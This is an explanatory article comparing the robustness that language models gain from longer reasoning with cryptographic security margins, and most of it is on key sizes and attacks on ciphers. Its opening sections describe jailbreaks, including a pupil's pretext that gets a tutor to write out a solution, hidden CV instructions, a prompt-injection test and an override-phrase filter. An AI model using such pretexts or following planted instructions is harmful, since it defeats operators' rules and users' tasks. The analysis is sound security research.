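# Can robustness from extra inference compute be budgeted like a cryptographic security margin?

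## Inference compute, attacks and the idea of a security budget

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a single input. In many current language models, much of it goes into generating intermediate text before the answer, which the companies selling these models call reasoning or thinking. Some models resist attacks better when they generate more of this text. A developer might therefore hope to increase security by having a model generate more tokens, roughly as a cryptographer increases it by lengthening a key.

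Cryptographers choose a key long enough that the best attack they know of would require far more computation than any plausible attacker could perform, with an allowance for faster computers and better attacks in the future. The security margin is the gap between the best known attack and one strong enough to make the system fail its purpose. Engineers can plan around this margin because it is a number. Whether extra reasoning can provide a similar number depends on how the models work and how people attack them.

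### How a reasoning model spends tokens

A language model generates text one token at a time, computing a likely next token from the text so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, describe how a reasoning model first generates a chain of reasoning tokens, then generates the answer from the input and the chain. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the chain can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, depending on the problem. OpenAI's customers cannot see these tokens but pay for them as output.

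The computation behind a chain is easy to estimate. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 2NL floating-point operations (FLOPs), or steps of arithmetic, to process L tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a chain of 1,000 tokens takes about 16 trillion FLOPs, and a chain of 10,000 tokens takes ten times as many. The approximation leaves out some computation that grows faster on very long texts, but it is good enough for estimating the defender's compute, which rises roughly in proportion to the length of the chain.

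Developers can raise the amount of inference compute with a setting in each request. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though few models accept the whole range. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of its developer documentation, lists five levels for the Claude models, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar control on models that otherwise adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request. ChatGPT users have a slider that starts at "Instant", and its upper steps are available only on certain paid plans, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Claude users can change the setting in a menu beside the send button. Higher effort takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*.

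These named levels influence how much a model tends to reason, but none of them fixes a number of tokens. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The exact figures that developers can set are maximums. According to Google, if a Gemini model reaches its output limit while still reasoning, the customer gets a truncated or empty answer and still pays for the thinking. Someone budgeting for security would want a guaranteed minimum number of tokens that the model will use on a hostile input, just as a 256-bit key has 256 bits every time it is used.

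Researchers who run a model themselves can get closer to a floor. Wu and colleagues used budget forcing to set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the reasoning reaches the chosen length, the software inserts a marker that ends it and prompts the final answer. If the model is about to stop early, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait" so that the model continues. Budget forcing controls the length of the reasoning, but this does not establish whether the added tokens are useful.

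### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its rules forbid. The attacker is usually the user. Suppose a school runs an AI maths tutor that may give hints but never full solutions. A pupil tells it that the homework deadline passed last week and that the teacher now wants a model answer for the noticeboard, and the tutor writes out the solution. The pupil needed no technical skill, only a pretext that made the request look acceptable. Real attackers want more harmful output than homework answers, and some of their jailbreaks contain strings of characters that no person would think of writing, which they find by automated search.

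In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task. The user may never notice. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, built a harmless laboratory version of this attack. The model receives an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore any text between two marks. The attacker controls only the text between the marks and tries to make the model answer "42" whatever the problem is. The correct behaviour is unambiguous, and it is easy to tell from the output whether the attack worked.

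In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Databases once had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers learned to prevent it because a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and any marks placed around a passage are part of that text. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and advises them to limit the damage it can do.

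Longer reasoning might help here because a model with no built-in separation between instructions and data has to work out from context which text to follow. In the arithmetic example, the model can write out in its reasoning that the request for "42" is between the marks and that its instructions are to ignore anything there. A model that answers immediately has no such intermediate step to use.

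### Success rates, access and the work factor

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which it succeeds. If an attacker tries 200 forbidden requests and gets 30 of them answered, the ASR is 15 per cent. ASR@N is the share that succeed within N attempts. Success is easy to judge when the attacker wants the model to output "42", but harder when the goal is forbidden advice. Zaremba and colleagues note that even human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer breaks a content policy, and many researchers leave the decision to another language model. An ASR therefore depends on the set of requests, the attack, the number of attempts and the judge, and changing any of these may change the ASR even if the model stays the same.

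Attack success rate (ASR) also leaves out how much effort the attack took. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models that receive the same forbidden request. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. ASR@10 is 100 per cent for both, although the second model took ten times as many attempts to break. They contrast this with classical security, where engineers measure robustness by the work factor, the effort required by the easiest known attack that breaks a system. (Cryptographers usually quote its base-2 logarithm, called bits of security.) Safes are similarly rated by how long they resist a skilled person with tools. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who drew up a famous list of design principles for secure computers in the 1970s, set the work factor apart as an idea familiar from physical security that applies "imperfectly" to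 computer systems, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*.

How much effort an attack takes depends on what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (its parameters) and can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and places various grey-box attackers in between. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the worst case is the normal case for these models. Wu and colleagues also consider whether an attacker can read a reasoning model's reasoning chain as well as its answer.

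An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence in place. For example, a filter that blocks any document containing the words "ignore previous instructions" would stop every attack in a fixed collection that uses the phrase. It would do little against someone who knows about the filter because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase. An attacker can adapt without seeing a model's weights, for instance by planning for a hosted model they know runs at high effort, although NIST includes adaptive attacks in its white-box category. A work factor that ignores adaptive attackers measures only the effort required by an attack somebody happened to try, which may be far more than the easiest attack requires.

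### What a budget would need

Let *d* be the computation that a defender uses on each answer, and let the work factor *W*(*d*) be the cost of the cheapest attack that reaches an agreed success rate. The definition needs a success rate because a model's output usually involves chance, so the same attack may work on one try and fail on the next. Cryptographers similarly state an attacker's effort and chance of success together. The question is whether anyone can measure *W*(*d*), extend the curve beyond the measured range, and rely on the result for years. If so, a company that wanted every attack to cost at least a million dollars until 2031 could read off the necessary *d* and decide whether to pay for it.

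Zaremba and colleagues present initial evidence that a model becomes more robust as it reasons for longer, without any training against particular attacks. Wu and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that the gain depends on the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, can see and can alter. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, starts from a similar worry about attackers with white-box access, but suggests that extra compute can help against them too. These views are compatible, because robustness can rise with reasoning in many settings without giving anyone a way to quantify it for attacks nobody has tried.

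A budget needs four things, and the next sections test them in turn.

1. It needs a unit of attacker cost. Zaremba and colleagues measured the attacker's resources by the length of the prompt for one attack, and by queries, optimisation steps or the number of instructions planted in a web page for others. There is no obvious rate of exchange between these. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose FLOPs, which put different automated attacks on one scale and convert into energy or money, but which do not count the hours of a skilled person who thinks up a new approach. Cryptographers have trouble with units too. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* treats an attack that takes roughly *n*^(1/2) processor steps on a problem of size *n*, but costs roughly *n*^(2/3) with all factors included. For *n* = 2^120 that is 2^60 against 2^80, a difference of about a million.

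2. It needs a known relation between what the defender spends and what the attacker must pay. Suppose the defender wants to make attacks a million times dearer. If the attacker's cost rises in proportion to the length of the reasoning, the defender has to reason a million times longer, which is hopeless. If every extra 1,000 tokens doubled the attacker's cost, 20,000 extra tokens would be enough. Both curves slope upwards, and over a short range noisy data might fit either.

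3. It needs a forecast of how attackers will grow. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, by Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul, assumes that the computing power available for a dollar doubles every 18 months, which comes to a factor of about 100 in ten years, and then considers how attackers' budgets may change as well. A forecast for language models has an awkward extra term. Attackers already use language models to write and refine their attacks, so progress in the technology under defence also improves the tools for breaking it.

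4. It needs a reason to think that no much cheaper attack exists. A work factor describes the attacks that people know about. For most encryption in daily use nobody can prove that a cheaper one is impossible either; cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are precise claims that some mathematical problem has no cheap solution, and which other cryptographers have tried publicly and for years to refute. On the machine-learning side, NIST observes that the widely used algorithms have no proofs of security in the information-theoretic sense (proofs that would hold however much computing power the attacker had), and that developers tend to adopt defences "because they appear to work in practice". A new kind of attack can therefore lower *W*(*d*) overnight, with the defender's spending exactly where it was.

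## How cryptography makes attack dearer than use

Most encryption systems let the user choose a number called the security parameter, usually the length of the key in bits. A longer key means more work for both the user and the attacker, and the system is useful only if the attacker's work grows much faster than the user's. How much faster varies enormously between systems. Adding one bit to the key of a good cipher doubles the attacker's search and adds almost no work for the user, whereas doubling the work a website does to check a password only doubles the work of guessing it.

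### Bits of security and cost elasticity

Bits of security are the base-2 logarithm of the work factor. Orman and Hoffman (2004), in *Determining Strengths for Public Keys*, count work in computer operations, so an attack of 2^80 operations gives 80 bits. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* defines the scale by an ideal cipher, where an attacker can do no better than try every key. A system has X bits of security if breaking it takes 2^(X−1) × T on average, where T is the time for one trial encryption and a comparison. The exponent is X−1 because the attacker finds the right key, on average, halfway through.

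Suppose an attacker can test a trillion keys a second. Trying every key takes about one second for a 40-bit key, 20 hours for a 56-bit key, and about ten billion billion years for a 128-bit key. On average, the attacker finds the key in half that time.

A cipher's strength can be lower than its key length suggests. Triple DES applies an old cipher, DES, three times with three 56-bit keys, for a total of 168 key bits, but NIST rates its strength at only 112 bits. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can list the 2^56 possible results of the first layer, undo the other two layers with each of the 2^112 possible pairs of keys, and look for a match.

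Even cryptographers are moving away from a single number for security strength. In a December 2025 draft of the next edition, NIST writes that better attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have "brought into question" the use of one figure for different types of algorithm. For newer algorithms it uses categories, the lowest of which requires an attack to take at least as much computation as a key search on a cipher with a 128-bit key. The categories account for both ordinary and quantum computers.

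Bits measure only the attacker's work. Cost elasticity also accounts for the defender's. It is the percentage rise in the attacker's work for each one per cent rise in the defender's. If the work factor *W*(*d*) is proportional to *d*^k, the elasticity is k everywhere. For large changes, the elasticity is easiest to calculate by dividing the bits gained by the number of times the defender's work has doubled. If the defender does four times as much work (two doublings) and gains 10 bits, the elasticity is 5.

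### Symmetric keys

In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and scrambles each block of data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds respectively. Moving from the shortest key to the longest increases the user's computation by about 40 per cent and multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by 2^128. The elasticity of the attacker's work with respect to the user's is about 260. NIST's only warning about speed is that the larger sizes "may be a little slower".

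The gap is so large because the user knows the key and runs the cipher once, while the attacker has to run it for every key that might be right. The gap would shrink if someone found a way to rule out many keys at a time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds, but the attack does not affect the full cipher that people use.

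### RSA

RSA lets strangers communicate without first sharing a secret. Each user publishes a key containing a large number N, the product of two primes, and keeps a private key that anyone could work out by factoring N. An attacker therefore has no reason to guess private keys. The fastest known method of factoring numbers this large, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

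steps. With exhaustive search, doubling the key length doubles the exponent. Here the exponent grows only a little faster than the cube root of the key length, so doubling the length multiplies it by about 1.35.

For a 1,024-bit N the formula gives about 87 bits of security, and for 2,048 bits about 117. It leaves out terms that matter at practical sizes, so it is better for comparing keys than for estimating the strength of one. NIST's estimates are at most 80 bits and 112 bits, a similar difference. In *RSA question*, Bellovin quotes a mailing-list message that uses the same kind of scaling to extrapolate from 80 bits of security at about 1,000 key bits to 252 at about 16,000. In NIST's table, a 15,360-bit RSA key is needed to match a 256-bit AES key.

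The user's cost follows from school arithmetic. Decrypting or signing means raising a number to a secret power, and an IETF draft on key lengths notes that this exponent has as many bits as N. The standard method does one squaring for each bit of the exponent, plus some multiplications. Twice the length means twice as many of these steps, and each takes four times as long, because long multiplication of numbers with twice as many digits needs four times as many digit products. The private operation therefore costs about eight times as much. (Encryption uses a short exponent that need not grow, so its cost rises only about fourfold.)

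Moving from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit RSA keys multiplies the user's computation by eight, which is three doublings, and adds about 32 bits of security, for an elasticity of about 11. Moving from 7,680 to 15,360 bits also multiplies computation by eight but adds 64 bits, for an elasticity of about 21. RSA users need far more computation for their security than AES users do, but each doubling of computation adds more security as the keys grow.

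These figures all assume that the number field sieve is the best attack. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. US agencies had said three days earlier that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed, advised people in a post to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (another public-key method) is affected (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). NIST labels its figures as estimated maximums, and that is the safest way to read them.

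### Merkle's puzzles

In 1974 Ralph Merkle devised a way for two strangers to agree on a secret over a line that an eavesdropper can hear. Alice prepares n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve, and sends them all to Bob. Every puzzle hides a serial number and a secret key. Bob picks one at random, solves it, and sends back the serial number in the open. Alice looks up the matching key, which they now share. Each of them has done about n steps of work. The eavesdropper has heard the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle contains it, and has to solve about half of them to find the right one, which takes about n²/2 steps.

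The attacker's work is therefore n² up to a constant factor, and the elasticity is 2. This gap can be useful. If Alice and Bob each do 2^40 steps on machines that run a billion steps a second, they wait about 18 minutes. The eavesdropper needs about 2^80 steps, which would take 38 years on a million such machines. But 128 bits of security would require 2^64 steps from Alice and Bob, which would take them almost 600 years.

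*Merkle Puzzles are Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary, 2008) proves that nobody can improve much on this with the same tools. It uses the random-oracle model, where everyone can query a function that returns a random but consistent answer to each question, and effort is measured only by the number of queries. If the honest users make at most n queries, an attacker can break any key exchange in this model with a constant times n² queries. The best earlier general attack needed about n^6, which had left open the possibility of a much larger gap.

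RSA avoids the limit because it relies on the structure of whole numbers, which a random function lacks. That structure gives the private-key holder a shortcut, but attackers can also exploit it with the number field sieve, which is why RSA keys have to be so long.

### Password stretching

Systems often have to turn the short, guessable passwords people choose into keys. *Secure Applications of Low-Entropy Keys* (Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues, 1997) proposes slowing each guess by applying a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length, 2^t times in a row. If the password is one of 2^s equally likely possibilities, a full search takes about 2^(s+t) hashes. With about 65,000 repetitions (t = 16), a 40-bit search takes as many hashes as a 56-bit search without repetition.

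The legitimate user also has to compute all 2^t hashes. Doubling the repetitions doubles the computation needed for both a login and a guess, so it adds one bit and the elasticity is 1. Suppose a login takes a tenth of a second and the password is one of about a million. An attacker with a similar computer can try them all in 29 hours. For that search to take a century, each login would have to take 50 minutes. The attacker would still need about a million times as much computation as the user, because that ratio comes from the number of possible passwords and stretching does not increase it.

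Stretching can do worse than this if the attacker finds economies of scale. Kelsey and colleagues prove that, for a suitable hash function, 2^t repetitions add at least t − 1 bits, so there is no significant shortcut through the repetitions. But an attacker can build hardware that only hashes, and if it makes each hash a thousand times cheaper, the system loses ten bits of security. An attacker can also compute the stretched keys for common passwords once and reuse the list against many victims. To prevent this, the system mixes each password with a salt, a value that differs between systems, periods or messages. The designers also warn against "cherry picking", where part of the search takes much less work than the rest. Searching 1/256 of the possibilities should take 1/256 of the total work.

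All this applies to offline guessing, in which the attacker has stolen data such as a file of hashed passwords and can test guesses on their own machines. In online guessing, they have to submit every guess to the live service, which can count failures, impose delays or lock the account. A limit of ten guesses an hour would spread a million guesses over more than eleven years, however fast the attacker's computer is and however little computation each login takes. The limit would not slow an attacker who already has the file of hashed passwords.

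The four systems are easiest to compare if each defender tries to make an attack take about a million times more work, which means adding 20 bits of security.

| System | Elasticity | Necessary rise in the defender's cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| AES, from a 128-bit key | about 250 | at most 1.2 times |
| RSA, from a 1,024-bit key | about 11 | about 4 times |
| Merkle's puzzles | 2 | about 1,000 times |
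| Password stretching | 1 | about 1,000,000 times |

AES users get more than they asked for, because the next key size up adds 64 bits.

### Bounding every attacker at once

A work factor measures only the work required by the most efficient known attack, and cryptographers would rather have a statement that covers every attacker with given resources, including those who use methods nobody has thought of. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) sets out how to make such statements with actual numbers, an approach called concrete security. In much of the earlier theory, the test was only whether an attacker's work grew faster than any polynomial in the security parameter, and an engineer can't choose a key length from that alone.

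Their method begins with a game in which a referee picks a secret key and tosses a coin. The attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length, and the referee always encrypts the left message or always encrypts the right one, depending on the coin. The attacker then says which side was encrypted. Pure guessing is right half the time, and the attacker's advantage measures the improvement over that, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. A security bound gives the largest advantage any attacker can have with running time t and q queries. Bellare and colleagues count time and queries separately because an attacker can usually buy more computing power more easily than they can get a victim to encrypt messages for them.

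One of their results concerns cipher block chaining (CBC), a common way to encrypt a long message in blocks. If an attacker sees m blocks of b bits each, their advantage is at most

2ε + (m² − m)/2^b,

where ε is the advantage they could get against the underlying cipher with similar resources. DES has 64-bit blocks. After 2^32 of them, about 34 gigabytes, the second term reaches 1 and the bound promises nothing. With the 128-bit blocks of AES, the same number of blocks gives a term of 2^−64. Lengthening the key would not help DES here, because the key length does not appear in that term. The researchers also found attacks that match the bound up to a constant, so the loss is real.

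The bound is conditional on a hardness assumption, that ε is small for DES or AES. But the proof shows that anyone who breaks CBC by more than the second term allows has also found a weakness in the cipher, so researchers can concentrate on attacking the cipher.

An attacker's chance of success grows with spending in different ways for different attacks. In an exhaustive search, the chance is proportional to the work, so a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a 128-bit key takes about 2^98 trials. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2015) points out that for the number field sieve, the chance jumps quickly from 0 to 1 once spending passes a threshold. He also distinguishes two groups of designers. The first wants an attacker with the available resources to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The second only wants an attack to cost more than it is worth, and chooses smaller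 keys. A company that wants every jailbreak to cost at least a million dollars is thinking like the second group.

### What an adaptive attacker may do

In the game above, the attacker may wait for each answer before choosing the next query. In a stronger version, called a chosen-ciphertext attack, they may also ask the referee to decrypt any ciphertext (encrypted message) except those the referee produced for them, since decrypting one of those would let them win immediately. Real servers can give attackers some of this power. If a server returns one error for a garbled message and another for a well-formed but unauthorised one, anyone who sends it ciphertexts can learn something about what they decrypt to.

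Counter mode shows how much difference this makes. It uses the cipher to generate a stream of random-looking bits, and flips each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. In the first game it has the best bound of the three schemes that Bellare and colleagues analyse. In the second game an attacker can beat it with two queries:

1. They submit a message of all zeros paired with a message of all ones, and receive a ciphertext.
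2. They flip its last bit and ask for the decryption. This is allowed, because the altered ciphertext is not the one they received.

Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so the answer is either all zeros with a one at the end or all ones with a zero at the end. The attacker then knows for certain which message the referee encrypted, and a million-bit key would not make this any harder. The attacker could not have prepared the second query in advance, because it depends on the answer to the first. Bellare and colleagues note that simple attacks defeat all three of their schemes in this game. Designers have since learned to add a check that rejects altered ciphertexts.

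The attacker in these games also knows exactly how the scheme works. This assumption follows Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who argued in an 1883 essay on military ciphers that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through captured equipment, former employees or patient study, and a design takes much longer to replace than a key. The principle also makes strength measurable, because the work needed to guess a random 128-bit key can be calculated, while the work needed to discover a secret design depends on who is trying and how lucky they are.

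### Which gap does longer reasoning resemble?

A language model has no obvious counterpart to a cryptographic key. Honest users and attackers submit prompts through the same interface, and the model spends reasoning tokens on both. An attacker's total effort is still the product of the effort per attempt and the number of attempts, so its elasticity is the sum of the elasticities of those two factors.

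Longer reasoning raises the price of an attempt at best as password stretching does. Someone who sends jailbreaks through a paid interface pays for the reasoning each time, so their price per attempt rises roughly in proportion to the reasoning's length, which contributes at most 1. In a prompt injection, the victim pays for the reasoning, so the contribution is 0. The operator of a hosted model can also limit attempts, as a login page does, whereas someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can test attacks offline for as long as they like.

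Any larger gap has to come from the number of attempts. If doubling the reasoning also doubled the number of attempts needed, an attacker who pays for them would face an elasticity of 2, as with Merkle's puzzles. If every extra 1,000 tokens doubled the number of attempts, the gap would widen as it does with a symmetric key. Growth slower than exponential but faster than any polynomial would be closer to RSA. An attacker who finds one input that works at every length of reasoning needs only one attempt, however much the defender spends, which would be worse for the defender than any of the four.

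## How key sizes allow for faster computers and better attacks

Computers get cheaper and cryptographers find better attacks, so a key that is long enough today may be too short in ten years. Lengthening it later does not always help, because an eavesdropper can record an encrypted medical file now and decrypt it once an attack becomes affordable. Cryptographers therefore choose a key that should still be long enough in the last year the information has to be secret.

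### A key length for 2036

Suppose a hospital wants the records it encrypts today to stay secret until 2036. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, published in 2001, gives a formula for the key size the hospital needs. The formula starts from a level of security that people accepted in the past and adds an allowance for each trend that makes attacks easier.

Lenstra and Verheul start from DES, a cipher with a 56-bit key that came into use in 1977. It was due for review every five years, so they assume that businesses could safely rely on it until 1982. They estimate that breaking DES took 500,000 Mips years, where one Mips year is the work a VAX 11/780, a computer of that period, could do in a year. Users who want to be more cautious, or less, can replace 1982 with another year.

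Two trends then add to the 56 bits. The computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and attackers' budgets double every ten years, roughly as the US economy had done. For protection until year y, a symmetric key needs

56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits.

From 1982 to 2036 is 54 years, which allows for 36 doublings of computing power and 5.4 doublings of budgets. Adding one bit per doubling to the 56-bit starting point gives 97.4 bits, so the hospital needs a 98-bit key.

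Lenstra and Verheul compared the first trend with designs for machines that search for DES keys. They scaled a 1980 design forward and calculated that a million-dollar machine in 1993 would need six hours for the search. Michael Wiener's detailed design from that year needed 3.5 hours. A much cheaper machine that others built in 1998 was about 24 times slower than the trend predicted, apparently because small machines of this kind are inefficient.

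The result does not depend much on the assumptions. If computing power doubled only every two years, the hospital would need 89 bits. If the hospital considered DES secure until 1997, it would need 86. These differences hardly matter to someone using AES, whose shortest key has 128 bits and would last until 2075 by the same formula.

RSA needs a further allowance because factoring methods keep improving. By 2036, an attack must require about 1.5 × 10^18 Mips years of computation to count as out of reach. In 1999 a team factored a 512-bit RSA number with less than 10,000. If factoring methods had not improved since then, the hospital would need a number about 2^47 times harder to factor, or roughly 1,800 bits. But over the previous 25 years, better methods had sped up factoring about as much as faster hardware had. Lenstra and Verheul assume that better methods will continue to halve the computation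 needed every 18 months. From 1999 to 2036, this reduces it by a factor of about 27 million, so the hospital needs a 2,912-bit key. The extra 1,100 bits make each decryption take about four times as much computation.

Past progress in factoring also gives this allowance some support. When Lenstra and Verheul started from a 333-bit number factored in 1988 instead of the 1999 result, their recommendations hardly changed. They had no comparable record for elliptic curves, where the best general attack had barely improved since 1978. For 2036, they recommend 185-bit keys if progress stays that slow and 232-bit keys if it matches progress on RSA, but they feared that any new insight into elliptic curves might be fatal.

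The required key size also depends on whether attacks are compared by computation or by money. Factoring needs general-purpose computers with plenty of memory, while a search for DES keys can run on cheap specialised chips. Lenstra and Verheul estimate that a Mips year costs about 2,600 times as much on ordinary computers as on these chips. If the hospital wants the two attacks to cost the same amount of money, a 2,400-bit RSA key is enough.

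Official advice follows a similar pattern. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists NIST's minimums for use until 2030 as 112 bits for symmetric keys and 2,048 for RSA. For that year, the formula gives 93 bits for symmetric keys and 2,493 for RSA, or 2,016 for RSA when measured by cost. NIST therefore requires many more symmetric bits than the trends do, but adds little or no margin for RSA, where extra bits demand far more computation from users.

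Lenstra and Verheul assume that attackers may be able to break larger keys than anyone has publicly broken. They say that after Wiener presented his 1993 design at a conference, someone offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85 per cent of the price.

### Margins counted in rounds

The formula assumes that nobody finds a much better attack on a symmetric cipher than trying every key. Designers protect against that possibility with extra rounds. Researchers attack versions of AES-128 with fewer than its ten rounds to see how far they can get. Their best attacks that cost much less than trying every key reach seven rounds, which leaves a margin of three. (A 2011 attack covers all ten rounds, but saves only a factor of about four.)

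Each extra round adds far more work for the attacker than for the user. *Too Much Crypto*, which Aumasson presented at a 2020 conference, puts the fastest attacks at about 2^16 steps for five rounds and 2^44 for six. The new attack on seven rounds that Anthropic published in July 2026 takes 2^89 steps, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green. The comparison is rough because these attacks need different amounts of data, but the sixth round multiplies the attacker's steps by hundreds of millions and the seventh by trillions. The user does about a fifth more work for the sixth round and a sixth more for the seventh.

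Anthropic's researchers found the attack with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its best predecessor, but still reaches only seven rounds. It also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks chosen by the attacker. At a billion blocks a second, that would take more than a million billion years. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green calls the attack a modest improvement on work from 2013.

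Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped to design the BLAKE2 hash function, thinks that margins of this kind are often too large. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) argues that designers are right to start with many rounds but rarely reconsider the number when years of attacks make little progress. The cipher ChaCha20, for example, has 20 rounds and a 256-bit key. The best attack on seven of those rounds took 2^248 steps in 2008 and 2^238 in 2016, which is still far too many to carry out. Aumasson proposes versions of several algorithms that run up to 150 per cent faster. For the hash function SHA-3, he suggested 10 rounds instead of 24, according to a blog post about the paper (*JP*, 2019). He was more cautious with AES-128, for which he originally proposed nine rounds instead of 10.

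He also argues on economic grounds that anyone with the money and machines for 2^100 operations could find an easier way into a system than breaking its cipher, so there is little point in a larger margin. On a phone or a cheap sensor, unnecessary rounds use battery power every time the device sends a message.

The best argument for keeping the extra rounds is that attacks sometimes improve suddenly. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. Until 2026 the best attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found an attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The 11 remaining rounds still protect users of the full cipher. In December 2026 Meta announced a smaller advance of the same kind on the cipher AEGIS-128L. Researchers using AI models extended a statistical test from two rounds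 to four and found no weakness in the full cipher, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026).

Aumasson still holds his earlier view in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026). He points out that Mythos Preview found no attack on full AES, and he predicts that language models will not break any established scheme. Symmetric ciphers mix simple operations that do not fit together algebraically, so an attacker has little structure to exploit. Most attacks on them track how small input differences affect the output, an approach researchers have explored thoroughly.

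This is persuasive for AES and ChaCha20, which many people have tried to break, but less so for LEA, which has had less attention. Even for AES, the saving has to justify changing a standard built into billions of devices. Dropping one round in ten saves at most a tenth of the computation, though SHA-3 users would save much more.

### HAWK, SIKE and quantum computers

Public-key systems are more vulnerable to sudden advances because they all, like RSA, depend on mathematical structure, and only a few known problems have a suitable structure. Green doubts that enough people have studied even the older problems, including RSA, to rule out better attacks.

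HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, lost much of its security margin in 2026. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in the field. The attack reduced the work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Aumasson estimates that the larger HAWK-512 has at most 108 bits of security, down from a target of 128.

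The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so doubling the key length would restore the lost security. But longer keys would remove much of the reason to use HAWK, since its main attraction was its efficiency. Green notes that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics. It combines known techniques more thoroughly than anyone had before, so the earlier estimate of HAWK's strength partly reflected how much effort people had put into attacking it.

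SIKE, a method for strangers to agree on a secret key, failed completely. Its public keys were unusually short for a system meant to resist quantum computers. In July 2022, NIST advanced it to the fourth round of an earlier competition. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key of the smallest recommended size in about an hour on one processor core. That size was supposed to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit AES key. Even the largest recommended keys took less than a day.

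The attack relied on a 1997 theorem about elliptic curves, which nobody had previously used against SIKE. The attack's running time grows only polynomially with the key length, so longer keys would not have protected SIKE. No allowance based on past progress could have covered this attack, because the best published attacks on SIKE had taken exponential time until then.

Quantum computers would have a similar effect on RSA, but with more warning. Lenstra and Verheul left them out because it was unclear whether anyone could build a large one. The number of steps that Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm needs to factor a number grows roughly as the cube of the number's length. The user's work to decrypt a message grows at the same rate, so the elasticity would fall to about 1, as with password stretching. Elliptic curves are vulnerable to the same algorithm. Symmetric ciphers are much safer,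 since the best known quantum search would at most halve the effective length of their keys.

Researchers estimate how many qubits the attack would need. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so the computer has to combine many noisy qubits into each reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million noisy qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million noisy qubits running for less than a week. He assumed the same hardware speed and error rate, so the reduction came from better algorithms and error correction.

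A twentyfold reduction in six years means the number of qubits required halved about every 17 months, close to the rate Lenstra and Verheul assumed for factoring on ordinary computers. Part of the reduction came from letting a smaller machine run for longer, so qubits multiplied by hours fell much less. But a smaller machine will probably exist sooner, which matters more to anyone planning a replacement. A forecast based only on how quickly engineers add qubits would give a date that is too late.

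### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

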